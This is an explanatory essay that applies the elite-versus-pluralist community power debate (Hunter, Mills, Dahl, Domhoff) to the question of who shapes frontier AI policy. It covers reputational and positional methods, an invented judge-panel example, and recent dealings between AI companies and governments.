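# Who Shapes Frontier AI Policy? Elite and Pluralist Methods from the Community Power Debate

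## What was the community power debate, and how can its question be asked of AI policy?

The community power debate was a dispute among American sociologists and political scientists, from the 1950s to the 1970s, over who governs American cities and which research method can show it. Some researchers found that a small, stable group of business leaders was behind most important decisions. Their opponents, the pluralists, found that influence was unequal but dispersed, and that different groups prevailed on different issues. Each camp had its own way of collecting evidence, so much of the argument was about method. The dispute soon extended to the national government.

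The debate's question also applies to artificial intelligence. A few companies build the most capable AI models, several governments claim authority over them, investors and foundations pay for much of the politics around them, and most citizens have no organised part in it. The main ways to find out which of these groups shape the rules still come from the methods of the 1950s and 1960s and the objections to each.

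### The works in order

Studies of American towns had touched on power before the 1950s, but G. William Domhoff, in *Atlanta*, dates serious work on the subject to Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* (1953). Domhoff, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has long defended the elite side of the debate, so he writes its history as a participant. Hunter, who had worked for community agencies before he turned to sociology, studied Atlanta, which he called "Regional City". He asked informed people who the city's leaders were and concluded that a small, stable group, mostly corporate leaders, set policy out of public view, while lower layers of organisations and officials carried it out.

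In *The Power Elite*, C. Wright Mills (1956) asked who held power in the United States as a whole. He answered that the heads of the largest corporations, the executive branch and the military held the positions that allowed them to make decisions of national consequence, and that they increasingly acted together. He placed Congress and pressure groups at a middle level of power, above a largely powerless mass of citizens.

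Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied first with two papers. In *The Concept of Power* (1957) he defined power formally and used the definition to criticize the Atlanta study, without naming Hunter. The informants had answered one general question about leaders. Dahl pointed out that if they had answered separately about taxes, schools and new industry, the same names might have headed every list, or different names might have headed each, and the published ranking could not show which. A year later, in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), he complained that believers in a hidden elite can always rescue the belief. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, believers can say that others rule from behind them, and they can repeat this for each new group that turns out not to rule. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, quotes Dahl calling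 it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously tried to test his main hypothesis on a range of specific cases.

Dahl then studied cases of his own in New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961). He concluded that many sets of leaders, each with a different mix of resources, had replaced the single elite that once ruled the city. Few people had much direct influence, but voters had indirect influence because elected leaders kept their preferences in mind.

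Other researchers applied both approaches to many more towns. Domhoff writes in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* that most social scientists stopped insisting on a single correct method in the 1970s, though some political scientists still accept only studies of decisions.

### What pluralists did not claim

Dahl, a pluralist, found inequality in New Haven, although summaries of the debate often say that the elite theorists found domination and the pluralists found equality. *Who Governs?* opens with the city's inequalities. In 1957, for example, the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the city's assessed real estate. Dahl described a pluralist system that was "a long way from achieving the goal of political equality".

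Dahl argued that inequalities in New Haven had changed from cumulative to dispersed. In the early nineteenth century, a man with more wealth than his neighbours usually also had more education, higher social standing and a better chance of public office. By the 1950s, a rich manufacturer might have no following among voters, while a politician from an immigrant family might have few advantages besides a following, but could use it to win office and then hand out jobs.

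Dahl also distinguished direct from indirect influence. People have direct influence when they successfully initiate or veto proposals, and in New Haven only a small number did. Voters have indirect influence because leaders anticipate their reactions, and he thought most citizens had a moderate amount of it. He admitted that the two are hard to tell apart from outside, since leaders also shape the preferences they respond to.

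Pluralism is consistent with a dozen people writing one AI law. It would be less plausible if the same dozen prevailed on chip exports, model testing and liability, or if the companies with the most money also had the best technical knowledge, the closest access to officials and the most public trust.

### Dahl's definition of power

In Dahl's definition, A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. In his example, a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right does not, even though they all comply, because they would have kept right anyway.

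A full statement of a power relation, Dahl wrote, needs four things besides the names of the parties. The base is the stock of resources that A can draw on, such as a president's veto or popularity. The means is what A does with the base, for instance threatening the veto. The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect. The amount is a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. When the two are equal, M is zero and no power relation exists.

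California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The companies got the outcome they wanted, but under this definition, whether they had power over Newsom depends on what he would have done if they had kept quiet. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a veto was 0.8 with their opposition and 0.5 without it, M is 0.3. If the chance was 0.8 either way, M is zero, and the companies, like the man on the street corner, had no power over the decision.

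Nobody can rerun September 2024 to measure p₂, so researchers have to rely on the evidence left behind. Dahl gave two conditions that help to screen it. A's action must come before B's response, and the two must be connected in some way. Checking the order of events can change who appears to have power. In one of his examples, a company president announces new policies and his officials obey at once, but every policy had come from the head of the sales department. A minister or senator who announces an AI rule may likewise be announcing a policy that came from someone else.

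Being on the winning side is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Dahl and two colleagues ranked the influence of 34 US senators by comparing how the Senate voted when each senator supported a bill and when each opposed one. No record existed of what the senators had done before the votes, so the three used the votes themselves. This created what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon, in which a senator who guesses which side will win and joins it ranks as highly influential. By the same method, an AI developer that endorsed a safety bill once it was certain to pass would also appear highly influential.

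The senators' ranks also changed with the subject. Senator Byrd ranked near the top on tax and economic policy and near the bottom on foreign policy. Dahl doubted that anyone could combine such results into one scale of power without arbitrary choices. For example, he could get ten students to attend a Friday examination, and the New Haven police could deter about half of the students who would otherwise overstay the parking limit near his office, but there was no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power. This is a reason to measure influence on AI policy within an issue area, such as chip exports, before making claims about overall influence.

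Dahl's measure of power ignores intention, so a company has "negative power" over legislators if its lobbying annoys them so much that they pass a bill it opposes. Domhoff's *Basics of Studying Power* starts from the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to produce intended effects. By that definition, the company has failed to exercise power.

### Four indicators

Nobody can observe power directly, so Domhoff treats it as an underlying trait of a group and lists four imperfect signs that indicate it. The table shows the records used for each sign, their possible counterparts in AI policy, and the main weakness Domhoff concedes.

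| Indicator | Records in the older research | Counterparts in AI policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Distribution of wealth, income and health | Company valuations, public contracts, exemptions from rules | Gains can be accidental, or the powerful may have conceded them |
| Who sits in the key posts | Lists of directors and officeholders | Company boards, agency appointments, advisory panels | A title may carry only formal authority |
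| Who wins decisions | Evidence of who initiated, changed or vetoed a proposal | Bill drafts, votes, vetoes, replies to consultations | Parts of the process stay hidden, and participants exaggerate or forget |
| Who is thought powerful | Interviews with informed people, then with those they name | Interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers | The choice of informants, the wording of questions and publicity can all bias the result |

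The last three correspond to the three methods of the debate: Mills's positional method, Dahl's decisional method and Hunter's reputational method. Mills also drew on the first by showing how large a share of wealth and income the corporate rich held.

Pluralists accepted only the record of decisions as evidence of power. They argued that a skewed distribution of wealth might have causes outside politics and that people in high posts might be figureheads. Domhoff answers that the record of decisions is perhaps the most defective evidence, because politicians have reason to claim credit or to blur what happened, and researchers can seldom use it with confidence until archives open or a participant talks. He recommends using all four kinds of evidence and trusting a conclusion most when they point to the same group.

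Looking for convergence is sensible, but it is weaker evidence when the indicators are not independent. An informant who names the head of a large AI company as powerful may be inferring this from the job title, in which case the reputational and positional records are one piece of evidence counted twice. Benefit alone is also weak evidence of power over AI policy, because a developer's valuation can rise when customers like its product, whatever legislators do.

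### What frontier AI policy is, and who takes part

Frontier AI policy means the rules, public or private, for building, testing, releasing and selling the most capable AI models. Companies write some of these rules themselves, such as internal policies on which tests a model must pass before release. In the United States, state legislatures and governors also make rules, as do Congress, the White House and federal agencies, whose rules include export controls on advanced chips. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, covers general-purpose models and many other AI systems. Governments also issue joint declarations at international meetings, such as the one at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, which are politically but not legally binding.

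Four groups recur in these arenas. Developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They control the models and employ many of the people who understand them best. Funders are the investors, donors and foundations that pay for AI companies, election campaigns or policy research. Examples are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Governments have legal authority and are also large customers. Broad publics are citizens outside organised AI politics, who act as voters, workers, residents near a planned data centre, or commenters on a draft rule. Their main resources are votes and numbers.

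The groups overlap. Google trains its own models and owns a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft builds models and has invested in OpenAI. Governments buy from the companies they regulate, and a developer's employees vote and often hold its shares. Dahl allowed the parties to a power relation to be roles and offices as well as persons or organisations, so Google can count as a developer when it lobbies over testing rules for its models and as a funder when it invests in a rival. Asking who influenced governments is more informative than tallying who signed what, because governments formally make every public rule and would appear to win each time.

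AI policy differs from city politics in ways that make all the methods harder to apply. Several governments can regulate the same AI model. A company that loses in Sacramento can ask Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, so a list of winners in one capital may be out of date once another government acts.

There are also only a handful of developers, so their executives will sit on many advisory panels and appear on most informants' lists simply because there is hardly anyone else to ask. Their presence is therefore weaker evidence of power than the presence of one merchant chosen from hundreds would have been in Atlanta. However, the small number of developers lets an observer check company by company whether they want the same thing.

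Companies also make decisions in private, such as when to release a model or how much testing is enough. Dahl's definition of power covers these decisions, since it applies to any relation among people. But his New Haven research dealt with public decisions, and applying its procedure unchanged to AI would leave the private ones out. Even for the US Senate, one of the best-documented bodies in the world, Dahl had to rely on final votes because nobody had recorded what came before them. Outsiders who study an AI company's decision to release a model seldom have even a record of a final vote.

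## What does asking insiders who matters reveal?

When no record of a decision is available, a researcher can ask insiders who was behind it, as Floyd Hunter did in Atlanta. *Who Rules in Local Communities* (Rice, 1982) distinguishes two versions of this reputational method. In the one-step version, informants list a community's leaders. In the two-step version, which Hunter used, the researcher compiles lists of names and a panel of judges then picks the leaders from them.

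### Hunter's procedure in Atlanta

Hunter had a history with the people he studied. After the Second World War he ran a neighbourhood club for underprivileged boys in Atlanta. In 1948 his employers fired him for letting Henry Wallace, the Progressive Party's presidential candidate, speak against segregation in their building. Hunter himself was the party's candidate for Congress in the city. He had noticed for years that policies on important local matters "seem to appear suddenly", while most citizens had no clear idea who had thought of them or was backing them. He returned to Atlanta as a doctoral student to find out where the policies started.

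He began by collecting lists of prominent people, as Domhoff describes. The Chamber of Commerce named business leaders, the League of Women Voters named government officials, and the Community Council named civic leaders. Newspaper reporters and civic leaders named people prominent in "society". Together the lists held 175 names.

Hunter then asked 14 judges to pick the top ten leaders from the lists. The judges were mostly upper-middle-class professionals who knew the city well. He took the 40 people with the most votes and managed to interview 27 of them. Among other things, he asked them who the city's most important leaders were, how well they knew the others on the list, and what the two main issues facing the community were.

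The interviewees could name anyone. Only five people from outside the list received four or more nominations, and Hunter added all five. Domhoff takes this as proof that the list did not dictate the answers, and it does show that the interviewees felt free to depart from it. But all 27 were chosen through the same 14 judges, so their agreement cannot show that a different panel would have led Hunter to similar people.

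Hunter also put most of the same questions to 34 leaders of the Black community and to 14 planners and welfare workers who advised the city's leaders. He claimed to have found only a representative sample of people near the centre of power in Atlanta, not everyone who mattered there.

### What the interviews found

Most interviewees believed that only a few people held power in Atlanta. They mainly named major owners, top executives and corporate lawyers of the biggest banks, department stores and other businesses. These leaders lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. They knew each other well and had firm opinions about who was gaining or losing influence.

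Their answers also varied with the question. A majority called the chairman of Coca-Cola the most important leader in the city, but 21 of the 27 said the chairman of Georgia Power & Light would be the best man to head a new policy committee. Domhoff explains that the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national politics and left most local matters to his vice presidents and lawyers. The interviewees evidently distinguished a leader's general standing from his usefulness for a particular job. A researcher who asked only the first question would have ranked first a man who took little part in the city's daily business.

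The leaders agreed almost completely on the city's main projects. Of the 26 who answered, 23 named the plan for growth drawn up by the Central Atlanta Improvement Association, a downtown business group. Nine named a plan for new highways to move traffic in and out of the city faster, and no other issue got more than four mentions. Of the 14 professionals, four named the growth plan, four named housing and slum improvement, and three named race relations. Black leaders mainly wanted better schools and housing. When Hunter repeated the question in 1970, the city's leaders again named building projects (a rapid transit system, an airport and a downtown sports and convention centre), while Black leaders named housing and jobs.

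Fame cannot easily explain this result, because the question was about projects, not people. The leaders had a common agenda that other groups in the city did not share. However, the judges may have produced some of the agreement by choosing men from the same downtown firms, and the result does not show that the leaders got the projects they wanted.

In Hunter's account, a policy idea usually began in conversation among friends, at lunch or at a club. The friends tried it out informally on other business leaders and changed it where necessary. If it still looked promising, they took it to one of two private discussion groups, which Hunter called the "49 club" and the "101 club". A committee might then work out which organisations to involve and who should represent the plan in public, while someone gave a newspaper a background story. The leaders often dropped a plan at this stage if they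 expected resistance from voluntary associations or the public. Otherwise the Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation formally proposed it, which was when most citizens first heard of it.

The leaders' habit of dropping plans that might meet resistance resembles what Dahl later called indirect influence, although Hunter is known for finding that the public had little say. Ordinary residents could stop some plans without knowing the plans existed, but they could not put their own plans on the agenda this way.

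Hunter also found several overlapping groups, or "crowds", within Atlanta's downtown business community, rather than a single pyramid of power. The banking crowd might take the lead on one issue and the utility crowd on another. Dahl also found different leaders on different issues in New Haven, so the two findings were closer than critics usually allowed. They disagreed about how different the leaders were. All of Hunter's crowds came from downtown business, so a change of leader did not bring in people with other interests. Similarly, in AI policy, if OpenAI had the most influence on one rule and Google on another, influence would be dispersed among companies, but developers would have prevailed both times.

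### The case against reputation

Hunter later used the method to study Salem, Massachusetts, and then national leaders. Many political scientists rejected it. Its most persistent critics were Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, and Raymond Wolfinger.

Wolfinger's first complaint, as Rice summarises it, was that the method ignores the scope of power, an objection Dahl also made. Polsby added that informants name the people active on whatever issues seem important at the time and overlook those who decided less visible matters that affected the whole community.

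Researchers can meet part of this objection by asking about each issue separately. In his 1961 doctoral thesis, *The Reputational Technique in a Cross-Community Perspective*, Erickson tested the method in four US cities (San Diego, Tucson, El Paso and Las Cruces) and two Mexican ones (Ciudad Juárez and Tijuana). He compared people's reputations for general influence with their reputations in narrower fields. For El Paso he also compared ratings from 1954–55 with ratings from 1958. He concluded that the method was an efficient and reliable indicator of influence. Reliable here means that it gives similar results when repeated. Such a method can still measure the wrong thing, for example if informants name the same famous man every time.

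The critics thought this was what happened. Polsby called the answers second-hand opinions, and Wolfinger thought citizens were poor judges of who had power. A person might gain a reputation from newspaper publicity or one success and then keep it for years. Informants might also confuse social status with power. Erickson's results are compatible with this suspicion. In all six communities, the people with reputations for influence differed sharply from the general population in education, occupation, sex and age. Most were men over fifty, and business occupations were the most common. These people may well have had the most influence, but informants relying on a stereotype of a leader would have produced much the same list.

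Wolfinger had wanted to abandon the method, but William Gamson, who studied 54 communities in New England, defended it by reinterpreting what it measures. He argued that reputation is itself a resource, because people with a reputation for influence find it easier to persuade others. A researcher who asks about reputations therefore learns who holds this resource, whether or not they use it.

Gamson's defence is convincing, but it justifies only a limited use of the reputational method. In AI policy, a senator might return a chief executive's call because everyone in Washington thinks the executive matters, giving the executive access that a less famous rival lacks. A reputational study could detect this advantage but could not show that the call changed the senator's vote.

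The political scientists Victor Jones and Herbert Kaufman made the same criticism of Hunter, arguing that he had assumed an elite from the start and had not shown that Atlanta would have run differently without it. In Dahl's terms, Hunter had no estimate of p₂, the probability that the city would have done the same things anyway.

Hunter's questions guaranteed that he would find some leaders, because the judges had to pick ten names, but not that the interviewees would agree. A 1971 study of two small towns in southern Ohio by Given and Mitchell gives a better idea of how much agreement to expect when informants have no list to choose from. In the town they called Riverview, nine judges nominated people who made things happen or kept things from happening. Given and Mitchell interviewed 18 of these people without showing them a list and asked who had general influence in the community. Six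 people received between 4 and 13 mentions each, and nobody else received more than two.

A list therefore cannot explain all of the agreement in such studies. But the result also raises one of Polsby's questions: how many top leaders are there, and what separates them from the rest? Given and Mitchell counted everyone with at least four mentions, which gave them six leaders. A minimum of eight would have given them five, and a minimum of ten would have given them three. Hunter's figure of 40 was a similar choice, so when a researcher reports that "a small group" runs a town, the size of that group is partly the researcher's decision.

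All six of Riverview's leaders held an office or a board seat in a local bank, a business or the hospital, so their neighbours may have inferred some of the leaders' influence from those posts.

Wolfinger's last objection was that a list of leaders does not show whether they are allies or enemies. Hunter had asked how well the leaders knew each other, but people can know each other well and still be opponents. In AI policy, for example, informants might name the chief executives of two rival developers. Their places in the ranking would be the same whether they were working together for a federal law or trying to defeat each other's proposals.

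### Jennings returns to Atlanta

M. Kent Jennings checked Hunter's results in the same city. In *Community Influentials* (1964), he compared people's reputations with what they had done in several issue areas. His main study produced 57 of the 59 names from his pilot study and 23 of the top 27 (85 per cent) from Hunter's research several years earlier.

This overlap is evidence of reliability. Jennings's comparison with actual decisions is more important, because it tests whether reputations correspond to influence. He found that most of the people reputed to be influential had been influential in at least one issue area. Those with the highest reputations also appeared to have more influence than those ranked below them. He concluded that the method measures more than respect, popularity or social status, although he thought its supporters claimed too much for it.

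Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from these findings. Rice reports that Jennings found pluralism where Hunter had found elitism, and Polsby used the study as evidence against Hunter. Domhoff calls it a complete vindication of Hunter and accuses Jennings of using his terminology to hide the result.

Part of the disagreement is about the phrase "one or more issue areas". Jennings's general conclusion fits if most of the leaders had influence in only one area, which would make Atlanta look pluralist, but it also fits if the same leaders had influence in nearly all areas, which would make Atlanta look more like a city with a ruling group.

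The rest of the disagreement is about which businessmen an elite theory expects to find. Jennings reported that the reputational method did not uncover the "economic dominants", his term for local manufacturers and the managers of branch plants owned by national corporations. This would count against Hunter if economic size alone gave people power in a city. Domhoff replies that branch managers have little reason to care who runs Atlanta, unlike those whose profits depend on the city's growth, such as downtown landowners, banks and department stores. He calls this second group the growth coalition.

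Some of Jennings's figures support Domhoff. At least 60 per cent of the people reputed to be influential worked in commerce, finance or manufacturing. The economic dominants among them came mainly from locally owned downtown firms outside manufacturing. The group included two Black leaders, one woman and one labour leader. But another 34 per cent worked in the professions or public administration, and Domhoff can only suppose that most of the group belonged to the growth coalition. He asked Jennings for the names to check this, but Jennings would not send them.

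Jennings's evidence rebuts the charge that Hunter had measured only publicity. It does not show that the leaders acted as a bloc, so "complete vindication" is an overstatement. Even Domhoff concedes elsewhere that Hunter did not study the political process very closely. For that process, Domhoff relies on later research in Atlanta by the political scientist Clarence Stone.

The argument over economic dominants applies to AI policy too. A researcher who expected the companies with the highest revenue to have the most influence on every AI rule would make the mistake that Domhoff attributes to Jennings. A chipmaker, for instance, has more at stake in export controls than in a rule about how developers test their models.

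### Asking about power over AI

A researcher who copied Hunter's procedure for AI policy would need lists of people from developers, investors, legislatures, government agencies, unions and civic groups. Knowledgeable judges would choose names from the lists, and the researcher would interview those people. To meet Wolfinger's objection, the researcher would have to ask separately about chip exports, model testing, state laws and other issues. The researcher could also usefully repeat Hunter's question about projects. If executives, officials and investors all named the same two priorities while union officers and residents near data centres named others, that would be evidence of a common agenda like the one in Atlanta.

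Decision makers in AI have answered questions about power, mostly their own. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) sent personalised questionnaires to 12 people in government, business, universities and civil society in North America and Europe. They chose people they believed had considerable power over how large organisations use AI. They asked each person to rate their own influence within their institution from 1 to 5, describe their contacts with interest groups, and say whether outsiders could reach them, but they did not ask who else was powerful.

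The paper presents the answers as anonymous portraits of respondents, including a senator, a public servant who works on AI policy, the scientific director of a research institute, a corporate designer of rules for responsible AI, and a rabbi. Most respondents felt able to bring about change in their organisations, but some rated their influence much lower than an outsider might. The senator reported having little influence over the people he worked with, though a panel of judges would probably have ranked him higher. A policymaker at an AI research institute reported minimal influence within it. Because some people are modest and others exaggerate, these self-assessments cannot replace a reputational ranking.

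The senator's account of lobbying is more useful. He said he could not consider all the details of so many issues without help from organised interests. He checked their claims independently and asked them who disagreed with them. He told them he would discount their view if he later discovered a major objection they had kept from him. Interest groups therefore influenced him by supplying information, but they could lose that influence by hiding the other side. This is one legislator's description of his own conduct, and he had an obvious reason to present himself as hard to mislead.

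Almost everyone who answered the question said outsiders could contact them. Mackenzie and colleagues doubt this, because the general public cannot in practice reach most of the respondents. The public servant also said yes, after declining to answer most of the other questions for "ethical, political, safety, and security reasons". A reputational study of AI policy would face the same difficulty, because officials who know who influenced a rule may be unable to say so. The researcher would then depend more on lobbyists, former officials and others who are free to talk.

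The paper ends with five hypotheses, including that informal influence over AI remains "elitist and siloed" and that large technology companies use both formal and informal channels strategically. Twelve questionnaires cannot test these claims. The paper calls itself preliminary and offers the hypotheses as starting points for other researchers.

Published lists of influential people in AI look more like Hunter's 40 names. Such a list is useful as reputational evidence only if the publisher says who nominated people, what question the nominators answered and how many votes each person received. Editors may also want a mix of countries and professions, or names that readers will recognise, and neither aim has much to do with influence on policy. The lists may also include scientists and artists who have never tried to affect a law.

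### How the choice of judges changes the list

The following example is invented, including all the numbers. It shows how far a ranking can depend on the panel.

Suppose a researcher asks 14 judges to name the five people with the most influence on American AI policy. Six are Washington lobbyists, four are congressional staff and four work at policy institutes. The researcher then replaces the six lobbyists with three state legislators and three union officers and asks again. The other eight judges give the same answers both times.

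| Person named | Votes from the eight judges who stay | Votes from the six lobbyists | Votes from the six replacements | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a large developer | 8 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| White House adviser on AI | 7 | 6 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| Chair of a Senate committee | 5 | 6 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Head of a developer's Washington office | 3 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
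| Investor who gives to campaigns | 4 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Governor of a large state | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Founder of an AI safety group | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| State senator who wrote an AI bill | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| President of a national union | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The first panel's top five are the chief executive, the White House adviser, the committee chair, the head of the Washington office and the investor. The second panel's top five are the chief executive, the adviser, the governor, the state senator and the committee chair. The governor and the state senator have replaced the head of the Washington office and the investor, although American AI policy has not changed between the two rankings.

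The committee chair stays in the second top five by a single vote, and only two of the six replacement judges named the chair. Only the chief executive and the White House adviser have majority support in each of the three groups of judges. Researchers should therefore publish each group's votes as well as the totals.

Hunter's second round of interviews might correct some of the bias. If the researcher asked the first panel's top five for more names, they might mention the governor. But all except the investor hold posts that would keep them in regular contact with Washington, so they might easily overlook the same people the lobbyists did. Drawing the judges from several places at the start would be a better safeguard.

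Each panel could also be right about a different issue. The lobbyists may have been thinking about bills in Congress and the state legislators about bills in their own states. Asking separately about federal and state law would show whether the panels disagreed about who had influence or only interpreted the question differently.

The chief executive's unanimous support on both panels is harder to interpret. The executive may have influenced many decisions, or may be the only person in AI whom every judge has heard of. The researcher could ask each judge to name a decision that the executive changed and explain how they know. If a judge mentions a clause in a bill, the researcher can look at the drafts and ask others who worked on them. If none of the 14 judges can name a decision, the votes are evidence of the executive's fame and perhaps of the access that comes with it.

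## Who holds the top positions, and do they act together?

When all the judges on a panel name the same chief executive, the reason may be the post itself. C. Wright Mills started with the posts instead of asking judges. He identified the largest American institutions, looked at who ran them and traced the connections among those people. Researchers can apply this positional method to AI policy using mostly public records. Showing that the people they identify act together is harder.

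### Mills's argument

Mills used the term "power elite" for the heads of three hierarchies: the largest corporations, the executive branch and the military. The elite he described in 1956 had taken other forms earlier. In the early republic, the same men moved easily between politics, business and the army. In the early nineteenth century, the elite became a loose set of overlapping groups. Corporations were dominant from the end of the Civil War to the First World War, and the Morgan banking interests alone held 341 directorships in 112 of them. During the New Deal of the 1930s, politicians balanced business, farmers and unions against one another, and no group could control the government for long. Mills therefore accepted that national politics had once been a balance of groups, but he thought the Second World War had ended that balance.

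A seemingly permanent military threat had since given generals and admirals influence far beyond defence. Large companies had come to depend on military spending, and their executives had taken over high government posts from professional politicians. Decisions in one hierarchy now affected the other two, so the leaders of all three had to deal with one another.

In Mills's account, people hold power through their posts. Someone who runs a large corporation or a government department controls its money, staff and information for as long as they stay in the post. The core of Mills's elite was people who had held top posts in more than one hierarchy, such as a corporate executive who becomes Secretary of Defense. The core also included corporate lawyers and investment bankers who acted as go-betweens, and he thought they did most to organise separate sets of leaders into one structure. The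 fringe consisted of people who took no part in a particular decision but whose views the decision-makers took into account.

Mills placed Congress and most organised interests at a middle level of power, where they bargained and blocked one another. Below them, he thought, Americans were turning from a public into a mass. In a public, almost as many people express opinions as receive them, and discussion can lead to action even against the authorities. As a public becomes a mass, most people stop expressing opinions and only receive them, and the authorities come to control how people can act on those opinions.

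Mills wrote of factions and clashing ambitions within the elite, and of an "uneasy coincidence" of economic, military and political power. He did not claim that the elite was a conspiracy or that it always agreed. He avoided the term "ruling class" because it assumes that an economic class rules politically, a question he wanted to leave open.

### What Mills counted and what he inferred

Mills gathered facts about the elite's wealth, family background, schooling, careers and posts. Most members came from the upper third by income and occupation, many had attended Ivy League colleges, and a noticeable share had held high positions in more than one of the three hierarchies. He inferred that these people made the big decisions. Domhoff concedes that Mills in effect assumed this, on the grounds that the organisations they ran had far more resources and connections than unions, parties and Congress.

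Mills warned against inferring the policies people will support from their backgrounds. A man from a rich family may champion the poor, and a politician can represent a group he does not belong to. Some people also get their posts because they are experts. A researcher therefore has to study what the elite decides as well as who belongs to it. Dahl complained that Mills had not examined any actual decisions.

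Mills had a partial excuse, because official secrecy hid many of the decisions a researcher would want to see. He wrote that there was reason to suspect, but no proof, that part of the elite was hidden. That may be true, but it is open to Dahl's objection that no evidence could disprove the existence of a hidden elite.

The sociologist David Riesman had already offered a rival picture in *The Lonely Crowd* (1950), written with Nathan Glazer and Reuel Denney. He thought the business-led hierarchy of the late nineteenth century had given way to "veto groups", such as trade associations, unions, farmers' organisations and professional bodies. Each group could stop measures that threatened it but was much less able to start anything, and no one was clearly in charge. Mills answered that this sort of balance existed only at the middle level of power.

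If Riesman is right, AI policy proposals should often fail when one organised group objects, and a company's influence should seldom reach far beyond its own business. If Mills is right, a few executives and officials should be able to start policies in several fields and carry them through despite other groups' objections.

### The posts and the ties in AI

A researcher following Mills would begin with posts like these.

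| Hierarchy | Posts | Holders, 2025–26 | What the post commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations that train models | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk | Testing, release and terms of use |
| Chip and cloud corporations | Heads of Nvidia and Microsoft | Jensen Huang, Satya Nadella | Advanced chips and computing capacity |
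| Executive branch | President, vice president, White House advisers, Commerce Secretary | Donald Trump, JD Vance, David Sacks, Michael Kratsios, Howard Lutnick | Executive orders, export licences |
| Military | Defense Secretary and the officials who buy AI | Pete Hegseth | Contracts, and exclusion from them |

Financial ties among them are easy to find. Besides Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI, Nvidia has invested in many of the companies that buy its chips, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. In August 2025 the administration announced that the government would take a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Nvidia and other firms then invested too. Trump personally holds Nvidia shares, according to Reuters, as cited in Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026)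 report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

Several officials came from business. Vance worked in Silicon Valley before he entered politics, Sacks is a venture capitalist, Lutnick ran the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, and Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. In 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. In the 1950s, Mills described the same movement of people between business, government and the military.

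Companies and officials also meet regularly. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that representatives of 24 technology companies met the Energy Secretary, Kratsios and another official in December 2025 about an executive order on AI in science. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to government testing of their models, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026).

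The meeting that most resembles Mills's picture took place at the White House on 4 August 2026. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft framework for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that only companies taking part in the voluntary process would know the details. The companies could therefore comment on rules for their own products, while the public could not read those rules. A researcher would need the drafts from before and after the meeting to find out whether the companies' comments changed the rules.

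Executives have sometimes intervened for one another. In the summer of 2025, Trump suggested that Intel should remove its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, because of his ties to Chinese companies. Nadella, Huang and Michael Dell, founder of the computer maker Dell, each contacted Trump or his aides to defend Tan, according to the news outlet Semafor's sources, cited in TechSpot's *Satya Nadella, Jensen Huang, and Michael Dell all urged Trump*. Trump met Tan on 11 August and then praised him publicly.

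Mills would have seen the three executives as protecting one of their own, but Microsoft and Dell had commercial reasons to want Intel stable because they have long relied on its chips. The three appeals came just before Tan's meeting with Trump, and the government took a stake in Intel soon afterwards, so it is hard to tell whether Trump changed his mind because of the executives, because of Tan or because he saw a chance to make a deal.

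### At the table with heads of government

On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had a working lunch with the heads of the main American AI companies in Evian-les-Bains, France. In *AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World's New "Power Elite"* (The Fulcrum, 2026), the political scientist Austin Sarat took the lunch as proof of Mills's thesis. He relied on a report by the news site Axios that the hosts seated the executives like heads of state. The executives asked for an international forum to set testing standards, and proposed that a coalition led by the United States write global rules for AI.

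Few lobbyists get to make a proposal to seven governments over lunch, so the event is strong evidence of access. Sarat does not report that any government adopted the proposal, so the lunch is not evidence of control. The guest list also fits Mills's account less well than Sarat suggests. Sarat notes that no military leaders attended, but Mills thought the military had gained more power than either of the other two hierarchies.

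Attendance at a signing is even weaker evidence. In May 2026 several companies planned to send executives to watch Trump sign an order on reviewing frontier models. Trump cancelled the event because he disliked the text, and later signed an order without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). A photograph of the original event would have shown the executives beside him, but he could still change his mind about the text after they had arranged to come.

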